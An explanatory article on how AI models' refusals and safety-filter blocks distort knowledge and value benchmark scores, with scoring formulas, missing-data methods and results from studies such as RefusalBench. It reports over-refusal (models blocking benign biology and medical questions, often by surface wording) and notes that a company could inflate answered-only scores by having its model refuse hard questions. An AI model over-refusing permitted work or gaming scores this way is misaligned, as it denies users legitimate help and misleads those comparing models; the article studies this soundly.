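# How refusals distort comparisons of AI models' knowledge and values

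## What a refusal is and why it matters to a comparison

Companies, governments and researchers compare AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them the same questions and marking the replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions or tasks, with a rule for marking them, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. The method works best when every model attempts every question, but some models decline questions that look dangerous. Others reply in a different language from the one the evaluator used, or write a paragraph where the marking program expects a single letter. The evaluator then has to decide how to score these replies.

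In June 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 behind filters that screened each prompt for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The testing firm Vals AI, in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), reported so many refusals that it had an older Anthropic model answer the refused questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 ranked second on a test of graduate-level science when those substitute answers were included and 94th when every refusal was marked as a failure.

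### Tests of knowledge and tests of values

A knowledge evaluation tests a model on questions that have right answers, such as exam questions in physics, law or medicine, and the score is the share it answers correctly. A value evaluation infers a model's opinions or moral leanings from its answers to questions that have no right answer. For example, an evaluator might ask the model to rate the statement "rich people should pay more tax" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The evaluator then turns the replies into numbers and places the model on a scale, such as left to right.

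The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar distinction in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It separates capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs certain tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in certain ways. Knowledge evaluations measure a capability, while value evaluations are closer to propensity evaluations because they concern what a model tends to say.

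A computer usually marks tests of both knowledge and values, which makes them cheap enough to run on dozens of models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes automated benchmarks as "a common measurement instrument" and counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use the results. Many of those readers will see only a model's rank and percentage, not its replies.

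### From question to score

An evaluator might test a model with a four-option pharmacology exam question about which enzyme a common class of pesticides blocks. The evaluator's program adds an instruction, such as "reply with one letter", and sends the prompt through the AI company's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Some evaluators also tell the model that it must pick one of the listed options, which makes the prompt a forced choice.

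A prompt may pass through a safety classifier before the model reads it. This is a separate program that screens requests or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model would do. Some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so a cautious classifier might block a question about them. The wording around a question can also trigger a classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply as one of the grounds for blocking a prompt. Test prompts sometimes ask for written reasoning before the final answer letter, so even a harmless arithmetic question could be blocked under this rule.

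Companies report blocks to the evaluator's program in different ways. Anthropic returns a successful response that contains no text and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. In a batch of requests, the refused ones have the status "succeeded". On Google's Gemini API, a blocked request fails with an error and returns no content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. A marking program that only searches for an answer letter will find none in Anthropic's empty response and may record a wrong answer. A program that takes Google's error for a technical fault may retry the question or leave it out. The same kind of block could therefore lower one model's score but not another's, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

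The evaluator can also set up a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a second, usually weaker, model to answer instead. The marking program then marks a letter that the model under test did not supply.

If the prompt reaches the model, the reply may still not contain a usable answer. The model may decline in plain words, or offer safe generalities and never pick an option. It may also reply in a different language from the question, which is called language switching. Conflicting instructions can cause this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a business that tells the model to respond only in formal English and a user who then writes in French. They suggest that the model might answer in both languages if nothing else settles which to use. That would suit a customer, but a program that expects French could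 have trouble processing the reply.

Format non-compliance is a reply that the scoring program cannot match to one of the allowed answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model might name the right enzyme but omit its letter, or reach the length limit before it answers. A classifier can also stop the model partway through a reply, and Anthropic advises programmers to discard the unfinished text when this happens.

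The evaluator's program then extracts an answer by searching the reply for a letter or passing the reply to another language model that acts as judge. This step can introduce errors. For example, a crude search could mistake a refusal that opens "A question like this one..." for a choice of option A. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators read the transcripts of failed or odd runs, since formatting errors and subtle refusals may not show in the totals.

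A non-answer is any reply that gives the scorer no usable answer, whether because the model refused, switched languages or didn't follow the required format. When scoring, the evaluator can count a non-answer as wrong, drop the question, or accept a fallback model's answer, and the score is calculated differently in each case.

### Learned refusals and classifier blocks

A refusal is a reply in which the model, or a filter around it, declines the request. A model that replies "I don't know" has at least attempted the question, but a refusal leaves open whether the model could have answered it.

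A refusal can come from the model or from a filter, which is a classifier that runs outside the model. A model learns to refuse in training and generates its refusals the same way it generates any other text. A filter can block text regardless of how the model behaves. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a filter that blocks a response gives the model no feedback. If a filter blocks the prompt, the model never receives it, so the refusal is not evidence of what the model knows or how it would have replied.

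Classifier blocks are easier to count than the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block carries a machine-readable code, while the model's own refusal arrives as standard text. Google also distinguishes the two for its image generators. When the model itself declines, the reply carries the code "STOP", which elsewhere in Google's documentation means only that the model finished its output normally. An evaluator who counts refusals by their codes will therefore miss the model's own.

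Companies can also adjust a classifier without retraining the model behind it. The Batch's article points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score that includes their blocks may go out of date even if the model stays the same. Google says it does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, but customers can choose how strict the filter is, and it is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. An evaluator who accepts every company's defaults may therefore be comparing a model that has an active filter with one that has almost no filtering. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

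### Why companies want refusals, and how they get too many

Some information can help people do serious harm, and a company that sells access to a model is responsible for what the model provides. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI says its goals include preventing serious harm to users or others and preserving its own "license to operate". Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to withhold real help towards mass-casualty weapons even from a person who probably has a legitimate purpose, such as vaccine research, because being wrong about that person could cause too much harm.

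A language model gets much of its knowledge by learning to predict text from large collections of documents. Refusal comes mostly from later training, in which the developer rewards some kinds of reply and penalises others. This training can leave a fact in the model but stop the model from stating it.

*From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes OpenAI's older method, in which the model judged the prompt and then either complied in full or refused. This method had trouble with dual-use questions, whose answers can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. OpenAI's example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone preparing a holiday show or someone building explosives. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI has instead trained models on the safety of their replies. It penalises replies that break its policies and, among safe replies,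 rewards the more helpful ones. A model trained this way can give general guidance and withhold the specifics. This suits many users better than a flat refusal, but it makes replies harder for a scorer to classify, because a long, courteous reply may not contain the requested number.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It happens partly because harmless and harmful requests can look alike. Askell and Carlsmith list as a fault misreading a request as harmful "based on superficial features rather than careful consideration". Over-refusal is also partly deliberate, because a stricter classifier threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a later version of the model in the opening example, it wrote that its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". It had chosen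 a wider safety margin because the model was more skilled at cyberattack and defence.

The companies themselves still see drawbacks to refusal. OpenAI concedes that a model "can be safe if it refuses everything", and Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caution as a risk as real as harm. Advanced exam questions in biology, chemistry or computer security share vocabulary with the requests that a company most wants to stop, so refusals on a benchmark tend to cluster in those subjects. A model can score normally in history and law while refusals sharply lower its biology score.

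### Ability and willingness in one number

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 chemistry questions. Both know the answers to the same 80 and would get the other 20 wrong. Model A answers every question and scores 80. Model B declines 15 questions that mention poisons, including 12 it knows the answers to. If the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, Model B scores 68. A reader comparing the scores would wrongly conclude that Model B knows less chemistry.

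Willingness to answer is a confound here, meaning a factor other than the one under study that also affects the result, so the result alone cannot show which factor produced a difference. The 12-point gap would look the same if Model B were fully willing to answer but knew 12 fewer answers. The International Network advises evaluators to define in advance what they intend to measure, and to measure its components separately or in a way that does not confound them.

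Whether 68 is the wrong number depends on that definition. It is too low as a measure of how much chemistry Model B has learned, but it is a fair measure of how many correct answers a teacher would get when using the model with a class. The Batch's article makes this point about Fable 5, arguing that a score taken with the classifiers removed describes a version of the model that the public cannot use. Readers are misled when an evaluator publishes one kind of score and they mistake it for the other.

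### Errors of amount and errors of direction

In a knowledge evaluation, the error from refusals is bounded because each missing answer could only have raised the score or left it unchanged. Model B gave 68 correct answers and declined 15 questions, so if it had answered every question, it would have scored between 68, if it knew none of the 15, and 83, if it knew them all. This uncertainty can still distort a ranking. A model that knew only 70 answers and declined nothing would rank above Model B, even though Model B might know as many as 83.

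Refusals can shift a model's average score on a value scale in either direction. An evaluator might present ten political statements and score each left-leaning reply as −1 and each right-leaning reply as +1. A model that answered all ten might give four left-leaning replies and six right-leaning ones, for a slightly right-leaning average of +0.2. If it instead declined three statements, on abortion and immigration, where its replies would have leaned right, the remaining seven replies would average about −0.14, and the evaluator would report that the model leans left. Scoring the three refusals as zeros would still give a left-leaning average of −0.1. Based on the seven replies alone, the average for all ten could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.2.

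The example assumes that the model had ten opinions and withheld three, but it may not have had all ten. The enzyme question has a right answer even if the model doesn't give it, whereas a statement about abortion has no answer key, and the company may have trained the model to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to adopt by default "norms of professional reticence" about its own opinions on contested political topics, while leaving it free to discuss the arguments. OpenAI asks its models to default to objectivity. Such a refusal may hide a leaning that other prompts might bring out. Or reticence may be the model's actual disposition, in which case an evaluator who assigns a score to the missing answer has invented an opinion for the model.

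## How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

A new pair of hypothetical models takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A refuses 20 questions and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Model B answers all 100 and gets 80 right, including 68 of the 80 that Model A answered. Which model ranks higher depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 refusals.

### The scoring formulas

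Let r be the share of questions a model refuses, and let a be its accuracy on the questions it answers. For Model A, r is 0.2 and a is 72/80, or 0.9. Model B refuses no questions, so it scores 80 under any rule that uses the whole test.

The refusals-as-failures score is (1 − r)a, which gives Model A 72. The answered-only score is simply a, which gives it 90.

The blended score is (1 − r)a + rf, where f is the fallback model's accuracy on the refused questions. It measures Model A and the fallback together. If the fallback gets half of the refused questions right, the blended score is 82. If the evaluator used Model B as the fallback, f would be 0.6, because Model B got 12 of the 20 refused questions right, and the blended score would be 84. The pair would then outscore Model B alone, although Model A would be unchanged.

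*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) describes another rule, from school testing. A skipped multiple-choice question earns a credit of 1/K, where K is the number of options, because a student who guessed at random would be right that often. A skipped question that asks for a written answer earns no credit, since a student can't easily guess it. Applied to refusals, the formula is (1 − r)a + r/K, and Model A scores 77. When refusals count as failures, a model that refuses 20 four-option questions scores about five points less than one that picks letters at random on them, and the credit removes that gap.

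The evaluator can also compare the models only on the 80 questions that both answered. Model A then gets 72 right, or 90%, and Model B gets 68 right, or 85%.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-failures | (1 − r)a | 72 | 80 | B |
| Guessing credit, four options | (1 − r)a + r/4 | 77 | 80 | B |
| Blended, with f = 0.5 | (1 − r)a + rf | 82 | 80 | A |
| Answered-only | a | 90 | 80 | A |
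| Common questions only | accuracy on the shared 80 | 90 | 85 | A |

Some evaluators combine the refusals-as-failures and answered-only scores by taking their harmonic mean, which *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists as the F-score. Model A's F-score is exactly 80, which ties it with Model B. But the F-score is unstable. It varied by up to 70% when Pan and colleagues used different instructions to make the same models more or less cautious on a test of short factual questions.

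### When the order changes

The refusals-as-failures score is lower than the answered-only score by r × a, which is 18 points for Model A. If another model answers every question and scores between 72 and 90, Model A ranks below it when refusals count as failures and above it when only answered questions count. A model that is 90% accurate when it answers falls behind Model B under the refusals-as-failures rule once it refuses more than about 11% of the questions.

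The choice of scoring rule hardly matters when models rarely refuse. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Leaving those conversations out changed the scores slightly, and the same models remained in the leading group. A refusal rate of 1.6% can change a score of about 0.63 by only about 0.01.

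In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. They scored each refusal as zero, then recalculated the rankings without the refusals. They say that counting refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding them describes the model when it complies.

The choice also affected how closely the tests agreed. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 with refusals scored as zero and 0.34 with refusals excluded. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.) Excluding refusals removed some of the disagreement between tests, but most of it remained.

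### What the missing answers could have been

If Model A had attempted every question, it could have scored from 72 to 92. In general, for a model with refusal rate r and accuracy a on the questions it answers, these worst-case bounds are (1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r, so they are r apart.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, prove a version of this result for ratings on a scale. They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or data. Model B's 80 falls inside Model A's range, so the test results alone don't show which model knows more.

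Model A trails Model B by eight points when refusals count as failures, so it would have to get more than eight of the 20 refused questions right, or over 40%, to finish ahead. It plausibly would have, since Model B got 60% of them right and was weaker on the questions both models answered, but the test doesn't prove it. If the evaluator publishes the 40% break-even figure, readers can judge how much the ranking depends on a guess about the refused questions.

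A longer test doesn't solve the problem. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), a paper on election polls, points out that the available data are uninformative about people who don't respond, however large the sample. It recommends that pollsters replace the usual margin of sampling error with a total margin that includes the largest possible bias from non-response. The total margin is

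½ × √(p²/N + q²)

where p is the share who responded, q is the share who did not, and N is the number of respondents. The margin applies to an estimate at the midpoint of the worst-case bounds, which for Model A is 82.

If we treat the 100 questions as a random sample from a larger pool, Model A's total margin is about 11 points. With four times as many questions and the same refusal rate, the part due to sampling would halve, from about 4.5 points to 2.2, but the total would fall only to about 10.2. Adding more questions could never bring the total below 10 points, which is half the refusal rate.

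### When answered-only scores flatter a model

If a model would have done worse on the questions it refused, its answered-only score overestimates its performance on the whole test. Model B's results suggest this is true of Model A. Model B got 85% of the shared questions right but only 60% of the ones Model A refused, so the refused questions were probably harder. If Model A's accuracy also fell by 25 points on those questions, it would get 13 of the 20 right and score 85 overall, five points below its answered-only score.

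If non-answers are left out of the score, a model could answer only the ten easiest questions and score 100%. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every non-answer as wrong partly to prevent this. The rule also keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model.

The organisers of PISA, the international tests of school students, have faced the same choice. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, they counted all missing answers as wrong until 2012. Since 2015 they have left questions a student never reached out of the score, but still count questions skipped earlier as wrong. Some specialists in educational testing argue that missing answers should never count as wrong, because scores then reflect students' test-taking habits as well as their ability.

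Robitzsch, by contrast, argues for scoring missing answers as wrong. Using the PISA 2018 mathematics data, he found that the treatment of missing answers could change a country's average substantially, and that for most countries, scoring them as wrong fitted the data better than a model in which skipping depended on a student's general tendency to respond and not on the particular answer. But he gives more weight to fairness than to fit. If a scoring rule rewards skipping, countries can raise their averages by encouraging students to skip.

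Only part of this argument carries over to AI models. A student who skips a question often can't answer it, so a score of zero may be roughly accurate, but a model that refuses for safety reasons may well know the answer. The concern about gaming does carry over, since a company could raise a score based only on answered questions by making its model refuse difficult ones.

A common mistake is to compare one model's score on only the questions it answered with other models' scores on the full test. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) does this with MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. Excluding Fable 5's 222 refusals moves it from last of four models to first. Based on the paper's figures, Fable 5 would have needed to get about 93% of the refused questions right to equal GPT-5's score on the full test. The refused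 questions do not look especially hard, since all three other models answered at least 179 of them (about 81%) correctly. Fable 5 therefore probably knew many of the answers, but we can't tell which model would have come first if it had answered them.

Partial refusals can have a similar effect. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, each model had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the models that declined most often generally appeared the most persuasive. Those models were also among the more capable, so skill may explain some of this. But each model was now scored on a different selection of paragraphs, and some selections may have been easier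 than others.

### Comparing models only on common questions

Scoring the models only on questions they all answered removes this unfairness. In the example, Model A's lead shrinks from ten points to five, because Model B also does better on the shared questions than on the full test.

The drawback is that the evaluator discards every question the cautious model refused. Suppose the 20 refused questions were the only ones about toxicology. The comparison would then leave out toxicology entirely, and a hospital choosing a model for its poisons unit would learn nothing from it about how well either model knows the subject, even though Model B answered all 20 questions and got 12 right.

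The shared set also shrinks as an evaluator adds models. If ten models each refused a different 5% of the questions, only half the test would remain. Adding one model that refuses many questions could therefore change the scores, and perhaps the order, of the models already on a leaderboard.

Dementaviciute and colleagues had this problem with MakeMePay, a test in which the model plays a con artist seeking a donation. Two models refused nearly every attempt, and once the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, none of the 250 attempts had a score for all fifteen models. In another test, which asked models to argue for a wrong answer in a debate, the number of items with a score for every model fell from 185 to 77. That test's reliability, measured by how well the rankings from two halves of its items agree, fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

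### Why refusals are rarely random

Whether an evaluator can estimate the missing answers depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

Answers are missing completely at random when every question has the same chance of going unanswered, regardless of its subject or whether the model would have got it right. An unreliable internet connection might cause gaps like this. The answered questions are then a fair sample of the test, so the answered-only score is an unbiased estimate of the full score.

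Answers are called "missing at random" when the chance of a refusal depends only on things the evaluator can observe. For example, a model might refuse half of all toxicology questions and no others. If it is equally likely to refuse the toxicology questions it knows and the ones it doesn't, the evaluator can use the answers it did give on toxicology to estimate the missing ones.

Answers are missing not at random when the chance of a refusal depends on the missing answer itself, even after accounting for the question's subject and everything else on record. This can bias an answered-only score in either direction. A model that declines when it is unsure withholds mostly wrong answers, which makes the score too high. A safety classifier that reads the model's draft might block a precise, correct account of how a poison works but allow a vague, incorrect one. The missing answers would then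 be mostly right, and the score would be too low.

Answers lost to safety refusals are rarely missing completely at random, because the refusals target certain subjects by design. Okonkwo and colleagues found that basic-science questions made up 92% of Fable 5's refusals on MedQA but only 45% of the questions it answered. In *HealthBench-Psych*, all three of Fable 5's refusals concerned diseases such as Alzheimer's.

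It is harder to tell whether refusals within a subject depend on the answer. On another medical benchmark, Okonkwo and colleagues found that 39 of Fable 5's 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. A filter that acts after the model has begun to answer could be reacting to the answer's content. The other 266 were empty, which is more consistent with a block based on the question alone.

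Researchers don't always make these distinctions. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) list safety refusals, slow connections and usage limits as causes of data missing completely at random. They also simulate data missing not at random, which they say could represent questions that trigger safety mechanisms, by deleting every wrong answer to selected questions. This is a reasonable way to represent models that don't answer when they don't know, but a poor way to represent a safety filter, which can block right answers too.

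### Weighting by the probability of answering

If answers are missing at random, the evaluator can give extra weight to the answers that stand in for the missing ones. Suppose Model A's test had 60 general questions and 40 on toxicology. Model A answered all the general questions and got 57 right. It refused 20 of the toxicology questions and got 15 of the other 20 right. That makes 72 right out of 80 answered, as before.

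Model A had a 50% chance of answering a toxicology question, so each toxicology answer counts double, once for itself and once for a refused question. The 15 correct answers become 30, and the estimated full score is 57 + 30 = 87. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each answer's weight is one divided by its chance of appearing. The estimate is below the answered-only score of 90 because Model A was weaker in toxicology, where it often refused to answer.

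The evaluator could instead predict the missing answers. Model A got 75% of its toxicology answers right, so the evaluator would predict 15 correct answers to the 20 refused questions, which again gives 87. The two methods agree here because the example has only two subjects and the evaluator knows the refusal rate in each. With real data, an evaluator has to use features such as subject, length and wording to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question and how likely its answer is to be right, and either estimate may be wrong.

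In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) study a method that uses both estimates. They apply it to missing human ratings of chatbot replies, but the same formula works for right and wrong answers. For each question, the evaluator starts with the predicted score, m. If the model answered, the evaluator adds (Y − m)/p, where Y is the actual score and p is the estimated probability of an answer. The final estimate is the average of these values over all questions.

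This estimator is "doubly robust": it approaches the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts that Model A has a 95% chance of being right on every question, so the predictions add up to 95. Model A got 57 of the 60 general questions right, which matches the prediction, so those need no correction. On the 20 toxicology questions it answered, the evaluator predicted 19 right answers but Model A got 15, a shortfall of four. Dividing by the 50% chance of an answer doubles the shortfall to eight, and subtracting eight from 95 brings the estimate back to 87.

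Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a true average of 5. In their largest samples, its mean squared error was below 0.06 when at least one of the two estimates had the right form, and above 2.3 when both were wrong. Inverse-probability weighting alone did just as badly whenever the probabilities were wrong.

They also used about 82,000 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people had rated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They removed some ratings using a formula based on each message's content, so they still knew the true averages. The averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their margins of error missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates came closer. For humour, the margin of error included the true value only when the researchers accounted for similarity between messages from the same conversation.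 Benchmarks need the same adjustment when several questions share a passage or a patient's case.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The researchers deliberately made the ratings go missing at random, but nobody can confirm that a safety filter behaves the same way. If the filter blocks Model A's correct toxicology answers more often than its wrong ones, 87 is too low, and nobody could detect the error from the 80 visible answers.

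Any correction, even one that uses a more flexible model, relies on assumptions that the data generally can't test, as Sadinle and Reiter (2016) explain in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*. They reanalysed a survey taken before Slovenia's 1990 vote on independence, treating each "don't know" as a missing answer. Their assumption about those answers led to estimates of turnout and support quite different from those of two established alternatives. An evaluator can similarly try several assumptions about the refused questions and report whether the ranking changes.

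### When a model refuses a whole topic

Weighting also requires every kind of question to have some chance of being answered. If Model A refused every toxicology question, the weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no toxicology answers to stand in for the missing ones. Predicting the missing answers from other subjects would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that Model A's performance in history or law indicates its performance in toxicology.

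Weighting helps little when a model answers only a few questions on a topic. Suppose the test had 79 general questions and 21 on toxicology, and Model A answered just one of the 21. That answer would get a weight of 21, so the estimated score would be 92 if it was right and 72 if it was wrong. These are the same as the worst-case bounds, so the weighting would add no useful information. Zeng and colleagues warn that their estimator can become unstable when the probability of an answer is close to zero.

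This can happen on real benchmarks. Okonkwo and colleagues gave 1,122 cases from RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, to Fable 5, which refused 1,115 of them. They could score only six of its responses. The worst-case bounds on the share of cases in which its first diagnosis was correct run from below 1% to above 99%.

To narrow such bounds, an evaluator needs information from outside the model's answers. Chen and colleagues propose using an imperfect stand-in for each missing value. In experiments based on real customer-service conversations, they had language models estimate each customer's satisfaction from the conversation, including for customers who had left no rating. This made the bounds about 89% narrower. The stand-in can be inaccurate, but among cases with the same true value and other known facts, it must be unrelated to whether the value is missing.

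For a model that refuses toxicology questions, an evaluator might use the answers of an older, less restricted model from the same company. This method would be unreliable if the questions most likely to trigger the new model's filter were also unusually hard or easy for the older one. The evaluator could check this only on questions where the new model's true answer was known, and there are none in a topic it always refuses.

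## Safety refusals in tests of knowledge

Exam questions in biology, chemistry and medicine require exact facts and rarely indicate who is asking or why. A system that decides whether to answer by judging the user's purpose therefore has little evidence to use. *GPT-5*, OpenAI's safety document about the model of the same name, describes yes-or-no refusals as "especially ill-suited" to subjects such as biology. A general answer may be safe in these subjects, but benchmarks usually give marks only for a detailed one.

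### Why harmless questions trigger refusals

A model may refuse a harmless biology question just because it shares vocabulary with dangerous ones. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on ordinary research tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. Agents that refused more of the ordinary tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio attributes this to surface wording, since the ordinary tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion".

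The correlation alone doesn't show that wording caused the refusals, because a generally cautious agent would refuse more tasks of both kinds. But nearly every agent refused the ordinary tasks more often than the hazardous ones, whose writers had avoided obvious warning words. That is hard to explain if the agents were responding to the danger itself.

Stating a legitimate purpose may not prevent a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study of protein-design prompts, tested four versions of the instructions, one of which described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every prompt about a hazardous pathogen or toxin under all four versions. A filter that responds to the subject of a prompt, and not to the user's intent, would be expected to produce this result.

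Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result to cause harm, although they can't rule out a keyword filter. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, three Claude models each refused more than half of the attempts at a DNA-fragment design task, but refusals were rare on a task about programming a laboratory robot. An average over a whole biology benchmark can therefore hide a few topics in which a model rarely answers.

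### The same task at three levels of risk

Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Within each set the task stays the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes. (A 2025 paper on answering questions from supplied documents uses the name RefusalBench for an unrelated test.) The prompts fall into three tiers:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
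- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires biosafety level 4 or is on the US government's list of dangerous "select agents".

Four of the 19 models came from Anthropic, two each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and one each from Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Each model received every prompt five times, with an instruction to act as a helpful computational biology research assistant. A panel of AI judges classified the replies, and no judge assessed a model from its own company. The refusal rates below include outright refusals, filter blocks and replies that deflected the request.

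On identical prompts, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. These seven models illustrate the range:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
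| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The benign column matters most for knowledge tests. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, three more Claude models refused about a third, and the other 13 refused 6% or less. If a test consisted only of these prompts and counted refusals as failures, Claude Opus 4.7 could score at most about 23% and Grok 4.20 at most 97%. Few exams consist entirely of protein-design tasks, so the effect on a typical biology score would be much smaller.

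A low refusal rate can mean that a model judges requests well or that it rarely refuses anything. To tell these apart, the researchers added 15 positive controls, prompts that any model with working safeguards should refuse. Each explicitly asked for a harmful result and gave no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of their 75 attempts: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and the four from Anthropic. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, so their willingness to answer benign prompts isn't evidence of good judgement.

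### The effect of the provider

Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for the type of task and level of risk. The odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four Anthropic models, which may behave alike. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this, ran from about 6 to 78. Anthropic's models refused 44% of benign prompts, compared with 13% for the others.

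The researchers found no clear difference between American and Asian models, though they had too few models to detect a moderate difference. The most restrictive model, Kimi K2.6, came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while DeepSeek's models refused almost nothing.

The judges gave the same reason, safety policy, for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models. This uniformity points more to standard refusals from a filter than to separate decisions by the models. The researchers therefore interpret the ratio of 21 as the effect of using Anthropic's service, including any filters around the model. A benchmark run through the same service would also record such refusals, even where the model itself could have answered.

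### Measuring discrimination with Youden's J

An overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Youden's J, a statistic originally used for medical tests, compares the two:

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate.

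In their main analysis, Weidener and colleagues treat the dual-use prompts as dangerous and the benign ones as harmless. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. This is the highest J of the 19 models, although Grok 4.20 ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, which refused the most prompts, has a J of 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

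J can also fall from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Claude Opus 4.7 could not improve on that. But the share of benign prompts refused rose from 33% to 77%, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. On a knowledge test with similar questions, the newer model could score lower than the older one even if it knew more.

The result depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe plausible research, and some people would want a model to answer them. Counting the positive controls as the dangerous prompts instead raises J for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.132 to 0.922 and lowers it for GPT-5.4 Mini from 0.379 to 0.064. The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the positive controls, so its values differ from the paper's main analysis. It also includes the later Claude Opus 4.8, which refused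 57% of benign prompts and has a J of 0.43, although two of the three original judges had been replaced by then.

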